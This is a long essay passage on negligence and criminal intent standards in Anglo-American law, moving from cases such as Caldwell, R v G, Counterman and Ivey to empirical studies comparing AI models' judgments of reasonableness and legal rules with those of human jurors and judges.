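A court that must set one standard for everyone should choose medium care, at an average total cost of $26. If it can tell skilled people from unskilled people, it should demand high care from the skilled and low care from the unskilled, which lowers the average to $23 when the two groups are equal in size. Personalising by risk saves the same amount in the example, but the court would demand high care from risky people and low care from safe ones.

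Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that expecting less of people because they are bad at something is not as absurd as it may seem, because most activities allow more than one precaution. A driver who cannot operate a complicated safety device need not install it, but he should drive more slowly because he is more dangerous without it.

The saving also depends on people obeying the uniform standard even when it suits them badly, and they may not. If a careless person has to pay only for the extra harm his carelessness causes, an unskilled person does better to ignore the medium standard. He spends $9 on low care and expects to pay $12 in damages, a total of $21, when medium care would cost him $24. He therefore already takes the level of care that a personalised standard would require of him. On these figures the saving halves, from $3 a person to $1.50, and all of it comes from requiring more care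 from skilled people. The efficiency argument therefore gives little help to the people Hart was worried about, who need the standard lowered.

### Incentives, equality and data

Personalising by skill can also discourage people from improving. In the example, an unskilled person spends $9 on the care the court demands. If he trains and becomes skilled, the court demands more care and he has to spend $13, even though his training has cut the total cost of his activity from $31 to $15. A sensible person might therefore avoid training. Lower standards would also make dangerous activities cheaper for people who are bad at them, which would encourage them to do more. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept both problems. They suggest that courts could judge people by the skill they should have acquired, but admit that this would require a lot of information.

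Personalising by risk works better in this respect, because a person who becomes safer can spend less on precautions. In the example, the reward is too large, because he saves $20 on precautions when the total cost falls by only $12. That may be tolerable, since he would save nothing under a uniform standard that everyone obeys.

One objection to personalised standards is that they are unequal, since two people driving down the same street would have different speed limits. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that a uniform standard already burdens people unequally. Medium care costs the skilled person $8 and the unskilled person $24, and personalising by skill would bring these burdens much closer, to $13 for the skilled person and $9 for the unskilled. Personalising by risk would make burdens less equal, because a person born with slow reflexes would have to spend far more on care than other people.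 They concede that this is hard to justify if he can do nothing about his reflexes, especially if he is also poor. Raising standards for skilled and risky people while leaving everyone else's unchanged would at least make victims safer, and is probably the easiest version to defend.

People also have to know what the law expects of them before they act. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that a driver knows his own reflexes better than he knows the average driver's, so a personal standard might be easier to predict. But he would have to predict the court's estimate of his reflexes, and many bad drivers think they are good. To make prediction easier, Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest a few broad tiers, such as speed limits of 15, 20 and 25 miles per hour for different drivers on the same road.

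The data are the weakest part of the scheme. Courts could use driving records and medical tests, which seem fair enough, but Ben-Shahar and Porat also discuss Facebook "likes", brain scans and investment habits. They cite a study in which liking the "Curly Fries" page predicted high intelligence. They warn that not every such finding should affect a legal standard. But a correlation like this describes people who resemble the defendant, so a court that relied on it would be replacing one reference group with another instead of measuring the defendant himself.

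Ben-Shahar and Porat also propose that courts presume every defendant to be highly skilled until he proves otherwise. Less skilled defendants would then have a reason to disclose private information, and those who refused would be judged as if they were highly skilled. They do not think privacy concerns should rule this out, since companies already collect much of the data, but a defendant who must reveal a medical condition to avoid a standard he cannot meet has little choice about disclosing it.

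### Mindreading in negligence cases

Teneille Brown, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts have ever judged negligence by conduct alone. In *Demystifying Mindreading for the Law*, she uses "mindreading" to mean the ordinary habit of inferring what other people think and feel. When her three-year-old son picked the tops off some lilies and told her it was an accident, she counted eight in a row and did not believe him. Adults make such inferences automatically, and Brown thinks jurors keep making them after a judge tells them to consider only what the defendant did.

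Brown argues that the legal rules themselves lead jurors to consider mental states. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and jurors can hardly decide what a defendant should have foreseen without considering what he noticed, knew and remembered. Because the rules treat this as a question about conduct, they give jurors no guidance on how to answer it. Jurors then make predictable mistakes, and tend to think worse of a defendant's state of mind if the injury was severe or if he belongs to a different social group from their own. In experiments, mock jurors were also more likely to find negligence when they learned that the defendant had thought the risk was high.

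Brown would keep the reasonable person standard but have jurors first decide whether this defendant was capable of foreseeing and preventing the harm, and only then whether he ought to have done so. This is close to Hart's inquiry into capacity, and it likewise leaves the victim uncompensated if the defendant was not capable. The fact that jurors infer defendants' mental states does not show that liability should depend on those inferences. People also judge witnesses by their looks, and the usual response is to try to stop them. But Brown is surely right that an inference made openly is easier to correct than one that everybody denies making.

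### Ability and intention

An AI arbiter might be able to estimate both a person's abilities and his intent, but negligence law treats the two very differently. The "reasonable you" standard depends on abilities and tendencies, so a court applying it would want to know how quickly a driver usually reacts, but not what he hoped to achieve by taking a particular road. Intent also requires different evidence. Years of driving data may show a good deal about someone's reflexes but almost nothing about his purpose on a particular evening, which a single text message might establish.

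Brain imaging has the same limitation. Eggen and Laury (2012), in *Toward a Neuroscience Model of Tort Law*, proposed using scans as evidence of intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence in injury cases. They acknowledged that the results were usually averages and that laboratory findings were hard to apply to real events. A scan made for a trial might help show that a defendant has a lasting impairment, but it can't show what he noticed on the day of the accident.

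Courts already count some of what a person *knew* among the circumstances. Menlove's five weeks of warnings mattered under the prudent-man test because a prudent man who had received them would have moved the rick. Similarly, if the contractor's chatbot history showed that he expected a delivery that evening, it would count against him, because a reasonable contractor who knew that would have put up a barrier. A message in which he called himself hopeless at planning would not excuse him. If he fenced and lit the trench as well as any careful contractor would, he was not negligent, even if he privately hoped that somebody would fall in. Holmes accepted that result because he thought the law was concerned only with what people outwardly do.

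## Why criminal law asks what the accused knew and intended

Holmes wanted criminal law to use outward standards too. In *The Common Law* he tested a murder defendant's foresight by what a man of reasonable prudence would have foreseen. English courts followed him for a time. But prosecutors in serious cases in England and the United States now usually have to prove something about what the accused actually knew or intended. Most of the argument is about how much they should have to prove.

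### Four states of mind

In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* for American states to adopt. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports that thirty-four states have adopted the code or drawn heavily on it. Section 2.02 of the code ranks culpable states of mind at four levels.

Suppose that before leaving the site, the contractor takes away some boards that covered the trench where it crosses the front path. The delivery driver falls in and breaks a leg.

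| Level | What the prosecution must prove about the injury | What the contractor was thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it was his conscious object | He took the boards because he wanted somebody to fall in |
| Knowledge | He was aware that he was practically certain to cause it | He wanted the boards for another job, but saw the driver hurrying up the dark path and knew what would happen |
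| Recklessness | He consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He remembered that drivers sometimes came in the evening, and took the boards anyway |
| Negligence | He should have been aware of such a risk | It never occurred to him that anyone would use the path |

The contractor's act and the driver's broken leg are the same in every row. If the driver had jumped clear, a contractor who acted with purpose would have failed in his aim, but one who acted with knowledge would still have got the boards he wanted.

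Recklessness is a mixed standard. The jury has to find that the contractor noticed the risk and that ignoring it was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his situation. The second finding distinguishes him from a surgeon, who also knowingly takes serious risks, but usually for a good enough reason. Negligence is an observer standard, but it is harder to prove in criminal law than in civil law. A contractor who skips a £40 barrier may have to pay for the injury, but under the Code he is criminally negligent only if he fell far short of reasonable care in failing to see the danger.

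If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. An honest mistake is a defence when it rules out the required state of mind, so a man who takes someone else's umbrella believing it is his own has not stolen it, however careless he was. But deliberately avoiding the facts is not a defence. Someone aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it is false.

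This assumes that jurors can tell the levels apart, but Ginther and colleagues found that people had difficulty distinguishing knowledge from recklessness.

### The reasonable man in English criminal law

In March 1960 Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich, in London, with stolen scaffolding clips in his car. Leslie Meehan, a policeman who knew him, told him to pull over. Smith accelerated, and Meehan clung to the zigzagging car for about 130 yards until he fell under an oncoming vehicle and died. Smith told the police he hadn't meant to kill Meehan.

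The trial judge told the jury to convict Smith of murder if, "as a reasonable man", he must have realised that Meehan was likely to suffer serious harm. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter, because the jury should have considered what Smith himself realised during those few seconds. The House of Lords, then the highest court, restored the murder conviction. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith*, Kilmuir (1960) held that once the jury found that Smith was deliberately doing something unlawful to somebody, it did not matter what he foresaw, or whether he thought about the consequences at all. Unless he was insane or had diminished responsibility, the only test was what "the ordinary, responsible man" would have expected to happen. Kilmuir quoted Holmes in support.

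Parliament changed the rule with section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. A jury no longer had to infer that a person intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. It had to decide from all the evidence whether he actually did. What an ordinary man would have foreseen was still useful evidence, since Smith probably noticed a danger that anyone would have noticed. But it was no longer conclusive if the jury thought that he might have panicked and noticed nothing.

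Fourteen years later, in *R v Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords brought the observer standard back for recklessness. Caldwell had set fire to a hotel while drunk, and said he was too drunk to think that people inside might be in danger. Lord Diplock held that a person who creates an obvious and serious risk is reckless if he notices it and goes ahead, or if he gives it no thought. He considered failing to think about the risk no less blameworthy than knowingly taking it.

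That is plausible for a drunk, who could have stayed sober, but much less so for a child. Seneviratne, in *Carry on Caldwell*, describes the case of a 14-year-old girl of below-average intelligence who would not have seen the risk however hard she thought about it. A lower court dismissed the charge for that reason, and a higher court reluctantly reversed the decision. In another case, a 15-year-old set fire to a barn where two friends were sleeping. The defence wanted a psychologist to testify about how much danger the teenager could foresee, but the judge refused because the evidence was irrelevant under Diplock's test. The test also had an odd gap. A person who considered the risk and wrongly decided that there was none might escape conviction, while one who never considered it was guilty.

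The rule ended with *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit some newspapers behind a shop and threw them under a wheelie bin, expecting them to burn out on the concrete. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The trial judge told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and it convicted them of arson. On appeal, the House of Lords overruled *Caldwell*. Under the new test, as stated in Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, the defendant must be aware of a risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances known to him.

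The courts in *R v G* accepted that neither boy had seen the danger, so nobody could defend the convictions by arguing that the boys' awareness was too hard to prove. Lord Bingham thought that a person who fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but that neither failing should expose him to conviction for a serious crime. His objection would be just as strong if courts could always establish what a defendant knew.

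### Criminal threats in the United States

American courts have faced a similar question about threats. Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife and others. A jury convicted him after the judge told it to ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because it read the federal threats statute as requiring more than negligence. It did not decide whether recklessness was enough, or whether the Constitution required any particular state of mind.

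It answered both questions eight years later. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. One message read "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you", and another told her to die. Whalen stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her concerts. A Colorado jury convicted Counterman of stalking. The state's appeal court upheld the conviction because, under an objective test, his messages were "true threats", which the constitutional right to free speech does not protect.

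The Supreme Court set that judgment aside, seven to two. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion kept the observer standard for deciding whether a message is a threat, which depends on what the message conveys to the person who receives it. But the opinion also required the state to prove that the speaker had some understanding of the message's threatening character. Recklessness is enough, so prosecutors can convict someone who was aware that others could regard his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

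Kagan justified the extra requirement as protection for people who never threaten anyone. A speaker may keep quiet about things he has every right to say because he fears misjudging how his words will sound, a court misjudging them, or having to pay for a defence even if he wins. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Requiring the state to prove a guilty state of mind gives him a margin of safety. Kagan admitted that some real threats would go unpunished because prosecutors could not prove what the speaker was thinking. She chose recklessness over purpose or knowledge to limit how often that would happen.

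Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have used the observer standard alone. She argued that neither the social value of a threat nor the injury it can do depends on what the speaker intended. She also thought the objective test already protected innocent speakers, because it covers only statements that express an intent to commit unlawful violence and that a reasonable listener who knew the full context would find threatening. Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried instead that a recklessness standard would protect too little speech. Under that standard, she wrote, a high school student still learning how to talk to people could go to prison for sending someone violent song lyrics.

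The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), accepts Kagan's reasoning for isolated remarks, which people can easily misread. But Counterman was on trial for stalking, which involves repeated conduct. The comment argues that an objective standard would chill little speech worth protecting in such cases, and that stalking itself silences victims, as it did Whalen. This seems right, and it suggests that the reasons for a subjective test depend on the conduct as well as the punishment.

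Accurate intent inference would reduce a drawback of Kagan's rule, because fewer people who knew they were frightening someone would escape conviction. It would not answer Barrett's objection, because the person who opens the message is frightened whatever the sender intended.

The contractor's text, "You'll regret this", might not count as a threat under any of these views, because after a quarrel about building work a reasonable homeowner could take it to mean a lawsuit or a bad review. If the context made it sound violent, a criminal court would still have to decide whether he realised that she might take it that way. An arbiter deciding only whether she could reasonably refuse to let him back on her property would mainly need to know how the text would look to someone in her position.

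### Dishonesty at the card table

In August 2012 Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million at a London casino playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat that normally involves no skill. The pattern on the backs of the cards differed by less than a millimetre between one long edge and the other. Ivey's companion persuaded the croupier to turn the most valuable cards round as she revealed them. The croupier thought she was humouring a superstition. When the casino used the same cards again, Ivey could tell whether the next one was likely to be valuable before he bet.

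The casino refused to pay, and Ivey sued. He admitted what he had done but said it was legitimate gamesmanship, and the trial judge accepted that he sincerely thought so. He lost in every court. Hughes (2017), in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords*, held that it was cheating whatever Ivey thought of it. Hughes did not need to decide whether it was also dishonest, but he used the case to restate the test for dishonesty, and the Court of Appeal adopted his version for criminal trials in 2020. It has two stages:

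1. Find out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. The belief need not be reasonable, although an unreasonable belief is harder to credit.
2. Ask whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest, given those beliefs. The person need not realise that they would.

After *R v Ghosh* (1982), juries also had to ask whether the defendant realised that ordinary people would think him dishonest. The judges in *Ghosh* had worried about a visitor from a country with free public transport who gets off a bus without paying. Hughes replied that the visitor is safe without the extra question, because he believes the bus is free, and not paying for a free bus is not dishonest.

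The extra question in *Ghosh* mostly helped people with unusual morals. Gilks kept about £100 that a bookmaker had overpaid him by mistake. He agreed that it would be wrong to do this to a grocer, but thought it was acceptable with a bookmaker. Hughes observed that under *Ghosh*, the more warped a defendant's standards were, the less likely a jury was to convict him. He saw no reason to excuse mistakes about what society counts as honest, since one purpose of criminal law is to set such standards.

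This is hard on people who had no way of learning the standard, and Hart's concern about those who could not have done better applies to them. But it gives an arbiter a useful distinction, because a person can be cleared by what he believed about the facts but not by his opinion of his own conduct. The judge already believed that Ivey did not think he was cheating, so a perfect record of Ivey's thoughts would not have helped him.

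### Why punishment requires a guilty mind

The usual argument for considering the accused person's state of mind runs as follows:

1. A criminal conviction publicly condemns a person as a wrongdoer and may take away his liberty.
2. It is unjust to do this to someone who does not deserve it.
3. What a person deserves depends on what he chose to do and what he understood about it, as well as on what happened.
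4. A court should therefore establish what the accused chose and understood before it convicts him.

People who justify punishment by its effects may reject the second premise. They think punishment should prevent harm. Holmes, who leaned this way, was willing to punish some people who could not help themselves if that protected everyone else. Intent still matters somewhat on this view, because the threat of prison does little to deter someone who doesn't know he is doing anything dangerous, and a person who meant to do harm may be more likely to do it again.

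Lawyers argue most about the third premise. Hart would have broadened it to include people who could have thought of a danger but failed to. Intending a harm does not always make a person guilty. A woman who shoots an attacker in self-defence may intend to kill him, and most people wouldn't blame her. Giffin and Lombrozo report in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law* that some scholars therefore want courts to decide only whether the accused had the required state of mind, without judging his character.

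Giffin and Lombrozo also explain that the earliest English law ignored mental states because its purpose was to get victims compensated quickly, before their families took revenge. Somebody who killed a neighbour's sheep had to replace it, whether or not he had meant to kill it. What he knew and intended became more important as the law turned to punishing wrongdoers, and as the Church taught that nobody should suffer punishment without deserving it.

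The argument is weaker when a court only orders compensation. The first premise no longer holds, and excusing the man who killed the sheep would leave its innocent owner with the loss, just as excusing Menlove would have left Vaughan to pay for his cottages. But a finding that a builder committed fraud condemns him and may ruin his business, and punitive damages are meant to hurt. An arbiter considering either has much the same reason as a criminal court to find out what the defendant knew.

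### Whether intention can make an act wrong

Philosophers also disagree about whether intention affects which acts are permissible, or only how much blame a person deserves for them. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing something good, even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that the blast will kill a hundred people who live nearby, and another kills a hundred civilians to terrify the rest into surrender. In the Model Penal Code's terms, the first pilot kills knowingly and the second purposely. Defenders of the doctrine think that only the first pilot may be acting permissibly.

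Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that whether an act is permissible does not depend on the intention behind it. In *Self-Defense* (1991) she imagined a pilot asking whether he may drop his bombs, and being told that it depends on what he would be intending. That seems absurd, because he needs to know about the factory, the neighbours and the war, and examining his own motives will not tell him. She later made a similar point about doctors. Suppose that only a fatal dose of morphine will relieve a dying patient's pain, and that the patient wants it. If giving the dose is permissible, it is still permissible when the only doctor available hates the patient and wants him dead. The doctor's hatred makes him a worse man than a kind doctor would be, but the patient should still get the morphine.

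In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon suggested that the doctrine of double effect still attracts people because they confuse two uses of a moral principle. They can use it to decide what to do, or afterwards to criticise how someone decided. The terror bomber reasons appallingly, and Scanlon thinks we mistake this for what makes his act wrong. In his view, the act is wrong because killing the civilians had no adequate justification. Scanlon allows that intentions matter in some cases, because they can help predict what a person will do next and can change the meaning of some acts, such as a show of friendship with a false motive.

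Warren Quinn defended double effect in 1989 by arguing that people have a special claim not to be made to serve someone else's purposes without their consent. The terror bomber needs his victims for his plan to work, whereas the other pilot would be glad if they were away. Defenders can also answer Thomson's example by saying that the pilot chooses a plan as well as an explosion, and the terror bomber's plan would require him to follow the civilians if they moved.

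That last reply shows that intentions matter when they lead to different conduct, and Scanlon can accept that. When the conduct would be exactly the same whatever the intention, Thomson's argument seems stronger. If she and Scanlon are right, an arbiter can usually decide whether the contractor was entitled to stop work without asking why he stopped. It would need his reasons only to decide how badly he behaved. Quinn might well agree in this case, since stopping work does not use anyone as a means.

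### How ordinary people use intention and outcome

Most people do not divide the matter as Thomson and Scanlon do. The psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Crime and Punishment* (2008), using short stories that separately varied whether a character wanted to cause harm, whether she believed her act would cause it, and whether the harm occurred. In one story, a student in a sculpture class welds metal with a partner, whose hand may get burned. The three variables give eight versions, from a complete accident to a deliberate and successful injury. Cushman asked people how wrong or permissible the act was, and how much blame or punishment the character deserved.

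People judged whether an act was wrong or permissible mainly by the character's state of mind, especially what she believed would happen. Her state of mind also affected how much blame and punishment they thought she deserved, but whether she had caused harm mattered much more for these judgments than for wrongness and permissibility. People therefore tended to judge a failed attempt very wrong, and to punish an accident more than its wrongness alone would suggest.

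A further experiment involved a runner who tries to poison a rival by sprinkling poppy seeds on his salad, wrongly thinking the rival is allergic to them. The rival is actually allergic to hazelnuts. In one version, he eats the salad and is fine. In another, the salad already contains hazelnuts, and he dies. Participants judged the runner *less* harshly when the rival died. Cushman's explanation is that people judge in two ways, by considering what the person who acted had in mind and by looking for whoever caused a harm. Once they have found another cause for the death, they seem to blame the runner less for his failed attempt.

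Cushman's results matter for any arbiter that takes ordinary judgment as its guide, because people give more weight to intention when asked how wrong an act was than when asked what should happen to the person who did it. The results do not refute Thomson or Scanlon, since people can be mistaken about what makes an act permissible and may interpret "was it permissible?" as a question about the person.

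How much ignorance reduces blame also depends on the kind of rule broken. In experiments that Giffin and Lombrozo published in 2016, participants judged an accidental theft much less harshly than a deliberate one. But ignorance made little difference to their judgments of offences such as speeding or shooting a migratory bird. American prosecutors need not prove a guilty state of mind for those offences, though nobody had told the participants this.

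## How AI systems judge what is reasonable

An arbiter who applies an observer standard has to work out what a reasonable person would have thought or done. Judges mostly rely on their own sense of this, and critics object that the reasonable person they imagine resembles a judge. An AI model has learned from the writing of far more people than any judge meets, so it might be better at estimating what a reasonable person would think or do. This is hard to test because lawyers have never agreed on what "reasonable" means.

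### Between the average and the ideal

Ordinary conduct can be bad, which is a problem for the view that reasonable conduct is whatever people ordinarily do. On that view, a court could judge the contractor by counting how many others fence their trenches. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Learned Hand refused to treat the trade's habits as decisive, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The average person is also an odd model for everybody else. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) quotes US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer's description of that person as "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

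Other theorists hold that reasonable conduct is what people ought to do. An arbiter then needs a theory of what people ought to do, such as Hand's comparison of the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and it cannot get that theory from a survey of public habits.

Tobia found that ordinary people blend the average and the ideal when they judge what is reasonable. He compared what they considered the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things that come up in legal disputes. They put the average delay before a criminal trial at seventeen weeks, the ideal at seven and the reasonable at ten. For the time a buyer should have to return a product, they put the average at four weeks, the ideal at six and the reasonable at five. Their reasonable amounts for loan interest and noisy events at a football field also fell between the average and the ideal. People seem to expect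 a reasonable person to do somewhat better than most, but not to be perfect.

Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India and Lithuania, and found a common core in their judgments of reasonableness despite differences in language and legal system (*The Nature of Reasonableness*, 2025). In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026), Tobia concludes that the evidence counts against the idea that ordinary people judge reasonableness by an intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

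Tobia thinks courts should use the same blend. The surveys alone can't establish that, since the public may be wrong about what the law should demand. So if an AI model gives the same answers as the public, that shows only that it can predict the public. Arbel points out that a court needs little more than this prediction for some legal questions, such as whether an advertisement would mislead an ordinary consumer. Constitutional limits on the police, by contrast, may deliberately override majority opinion. Negligence falls in between, because it depends on both what people do and what they should do.

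### Simulated jurors

In three experiments on negligence, consent and contract, Arbel asked AI models questions that other researchers had already asked people. The experiments produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions in total.

Arbel tested models on invented cases in thousands of separate sessions. He invented the cases because a model asked about a real one, such as the Pepsi fighter jet case, may just repeat how it ended. He used separate sessions because a model shown two versions of a case side by side may infer which difference the researcher cares about and answer to suit. A model accessed through a programming interface starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so he could treat every session as a new participant, give it one version of a case at random, and compare the answers. He ran each experiment with and without personas, which were instructions to answer as a particular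 kind of person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who owns her home and leans Democrat.

The negligence experiment copied one in Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), which asked 99 people to read about accidents and rate, on a 21-point scale, how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. Ratings rose by about 5 points when the precaution was common, but by only 1.1 points when it was worth its cost, a difference that could have been due to chance.

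Seven models, answering with personas, also gave more weight to custom than to cost, but both factors affected them more than they affected people. The models' ratings rose by 9.7 points when the precaution was common, about twice the effect on people, and by 4.4 points when it was worth its cost, about four times the effect on people. Among the individual models, Mistral Medium came closest to the human results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to cost than to custom.

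Textbooks stress cost and treat custom only as evidence, so Arbel takes the overall ranking as a sign that models have learned how people really judge carelessness. The size of the cost effect suggests that the models learned from the textbooks too. He accepts that this is possible, although Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect a real effect in people. Without personas, the models' cost effect grew to 6.75 points. This matters because an AI arbiter would presumably answer without a persona unless told to adopt one.

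The models exaggerate the effect of custom, and this could decide cases. Suppose that only one in ten local contractors puts a barrier round a trench overnight, although the barrier costs much less than the injuries it would prevent. Jaeger's participants would probably judge a contractor who left it out more leniently because the omission is common, and the models would probably be more lenient still. An arbiter that relied on the models would be too forgiving in careless trades, where the law has most reason to require more care than is customary.

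The consent experiment produced a worse distortion. In a story by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys a product only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. The clerk lies about what the product is in one version, and about whether the customer will get the points in the other. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but also that he had consented more fully when told that lie. Seven of eight models rated the lie about the points as more important, and seven rated his consent as fuller after it.

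Arbel counts this as a successful replication because the ratings moved in the same direction. But after the lie about the points, people rated the customer's consent at 4.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the models rated it at 2.42. People leaned slightly towards saying that he had consented, and the models leaned clearly the other way. An arbiter has to decide whether he consented, so for that purpose the replication failed. Arbel says that models are better at identifying what tends to matter than at judging how much it matters.

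In the contract experiment, a company tells a customer there is no fee, then charges $2.99 for each payment under a clause in the fine print. People rated the charge low for fairness, higher for consent, and highest for the chance that a court would enforce it. All eight models' ratings followed the same order. Five models' ratings were closer to the public's and three were closer to those of people with legal training, but this split could easily be due to chance.

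Arbel recommends that judges use such simulations to check their intuitions, not to replace their judgment. Courts would have to disclose the model and the prompt, and the parties could challenge them or try others. These recommendations seem about right given his evidence. None of his experiments tested what an ambiguous message would convey to a particular recipient, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would interpret the homeowner's "I'm done".

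### Twenty-six models and 500 people

Arbel mostly measured how judgments change when the facts change, while Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared people's answers with models' answers. They put Tobia's thirteen questions and twelve more to 500 people recruited online. About half the people said what amount of each thing was reasonable, and the rest said what amount was ideal. Twenty-six models from six companies gave the reasonable amount twenty times per question, as a number without any reasoning.

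The models' answers usually fell within the range of human answers, and on questions such as how long a building project may overrun, the two sets were almost indistinguishable. But the models agreed with each other much more than people did. Nearly every model answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Most put the reasonable price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50, while people's answers typically differed from their median by about $75. Patel and colleagues write that the models treated a flexible legal standard as if it were a fixed rule. On five questions, however, including one about lawyers' fees, the models' answers varied more than people's.

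The models also tended to favour the government and companies. These are the middle answers (medians) for the clearest examples:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
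| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on an ex-employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues say that the models' typical answer was never wildly different from people's, which seems inconsistent with a ninefold difference over detention. They also think it unlikely that models had seen the answers in training. But US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order, and some states treat 24 hours as proper notice from a landlord. The models may have been recalling rules that most of the 500 people did not know. If so, the models' answers could be better guides to the law than to public opinion, and their tilt towards the government would partly reflect existing legislation.

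Other answers leaned the opposite way. The models gave lower figures than people did for what a city may charge for a demonstration permit, how many data breaches a technology company may have in a year, and how much a builder may add to a $10,000 contract. Patel and colleagues did not design the questions to detect bias, and they present this result as a reason for further study. Further study is warranted because an arbiter will often decide disputes between a company and an individual.

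They also treated each demographic group's answers as a profile of 25 numbers and measured how closely the models' profiles matched it. Every family of models matched men better than women, white people better than others, people aged 45 and over better than younger people, and people with a bachelor's degree better than those without one.

The differences were small. The largest was by education, with an average similarity of 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for the rest, where 1 would be a perfect match. The human groups gave reliably different answers to only three of the 25 questions. Men and women may disagree more about whether a man's mistake about sexual consent was reasonable, and black and white people may disagree more about a police stop. Even a slight lean towards one group's view could matter more in those cases. All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may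 lean differently.

### Why following the law is a different skill

The most impressive scores for AI judges come from tests of whether they apply legal rules correctly, not of how they judge what is reasonable. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. A woman had been seriously injured in a car crash, and the judge had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. Kansas capped her damages for pain and similar losses at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52% of the time.

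The question in this experiment was which state's law applied, not whether the driver had been careful or what a reasonable person would have understood. In some versions of the case, a Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. In others, a South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That standard is flexible, but Klerman and Spamann scored the law of the state where both people lived as the only right answer.

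Posner and Saran doubt this. The court also had to consider where the injury and the careless driving took place, and one human judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. The experiment counted that choice as an error, though it may have been a sensible use of the discretion the standard allows. The human judges also applied the damages cap less often than the law required, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. Whether they judged badly depends on how much room the law should leave for mercy.

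GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it chose the state where the two people lived regardless of the rule. A test with only South Dakota cases would have wrongly made the model seem to apply a flexible standard perfectly.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the appeal of a general convicted of aiding war crimes, which 31 federal judges had also decided. They varied the precedent and whether the general seemed remorseful or contemptuous. The judges were more lenient when he seemed remorseful, although his attitude was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored it and followed the precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment.

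Ignoring irrelevant sympathy and consistently following clear rules are advantages in an arbiter. But a reasonableness standard leaves the arbiter to decide how much each circumstance should count, and a model that consistently gives one answer may do so even when the case has no single right answer. Running the model repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. Posner and Saran accept that their 200 runs measure one model's average response, not the views of 200 judges, and the same limit applies to Arbel's thousands of sessions.

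### Ninety-nine disputes at a crypto exchange

Most of this evidence comes from invented cases. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test of AI models on 99 real cases from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Customers had complained about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some of these complaints to Kleros, a company whose system picks members of the public at random to act as jurors. Three people from Kleros wrote the article. The models received the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors.

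ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in fourteen, which was closer to the jurors' results. Both models sided with the company in the great majority of cases, although the paper describes them as having opposite leanings. The comparison can't show which model was more accurate, because nobody independently established who should have won.

The change between two versions of the same model is more troubling. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same decision as its predecessor in 88 of the 99 disputes. In ten of the other eleven, it ruled for the company where its predecessor had ruled for the customer, and the company's success rate rose from 86% to 95%.

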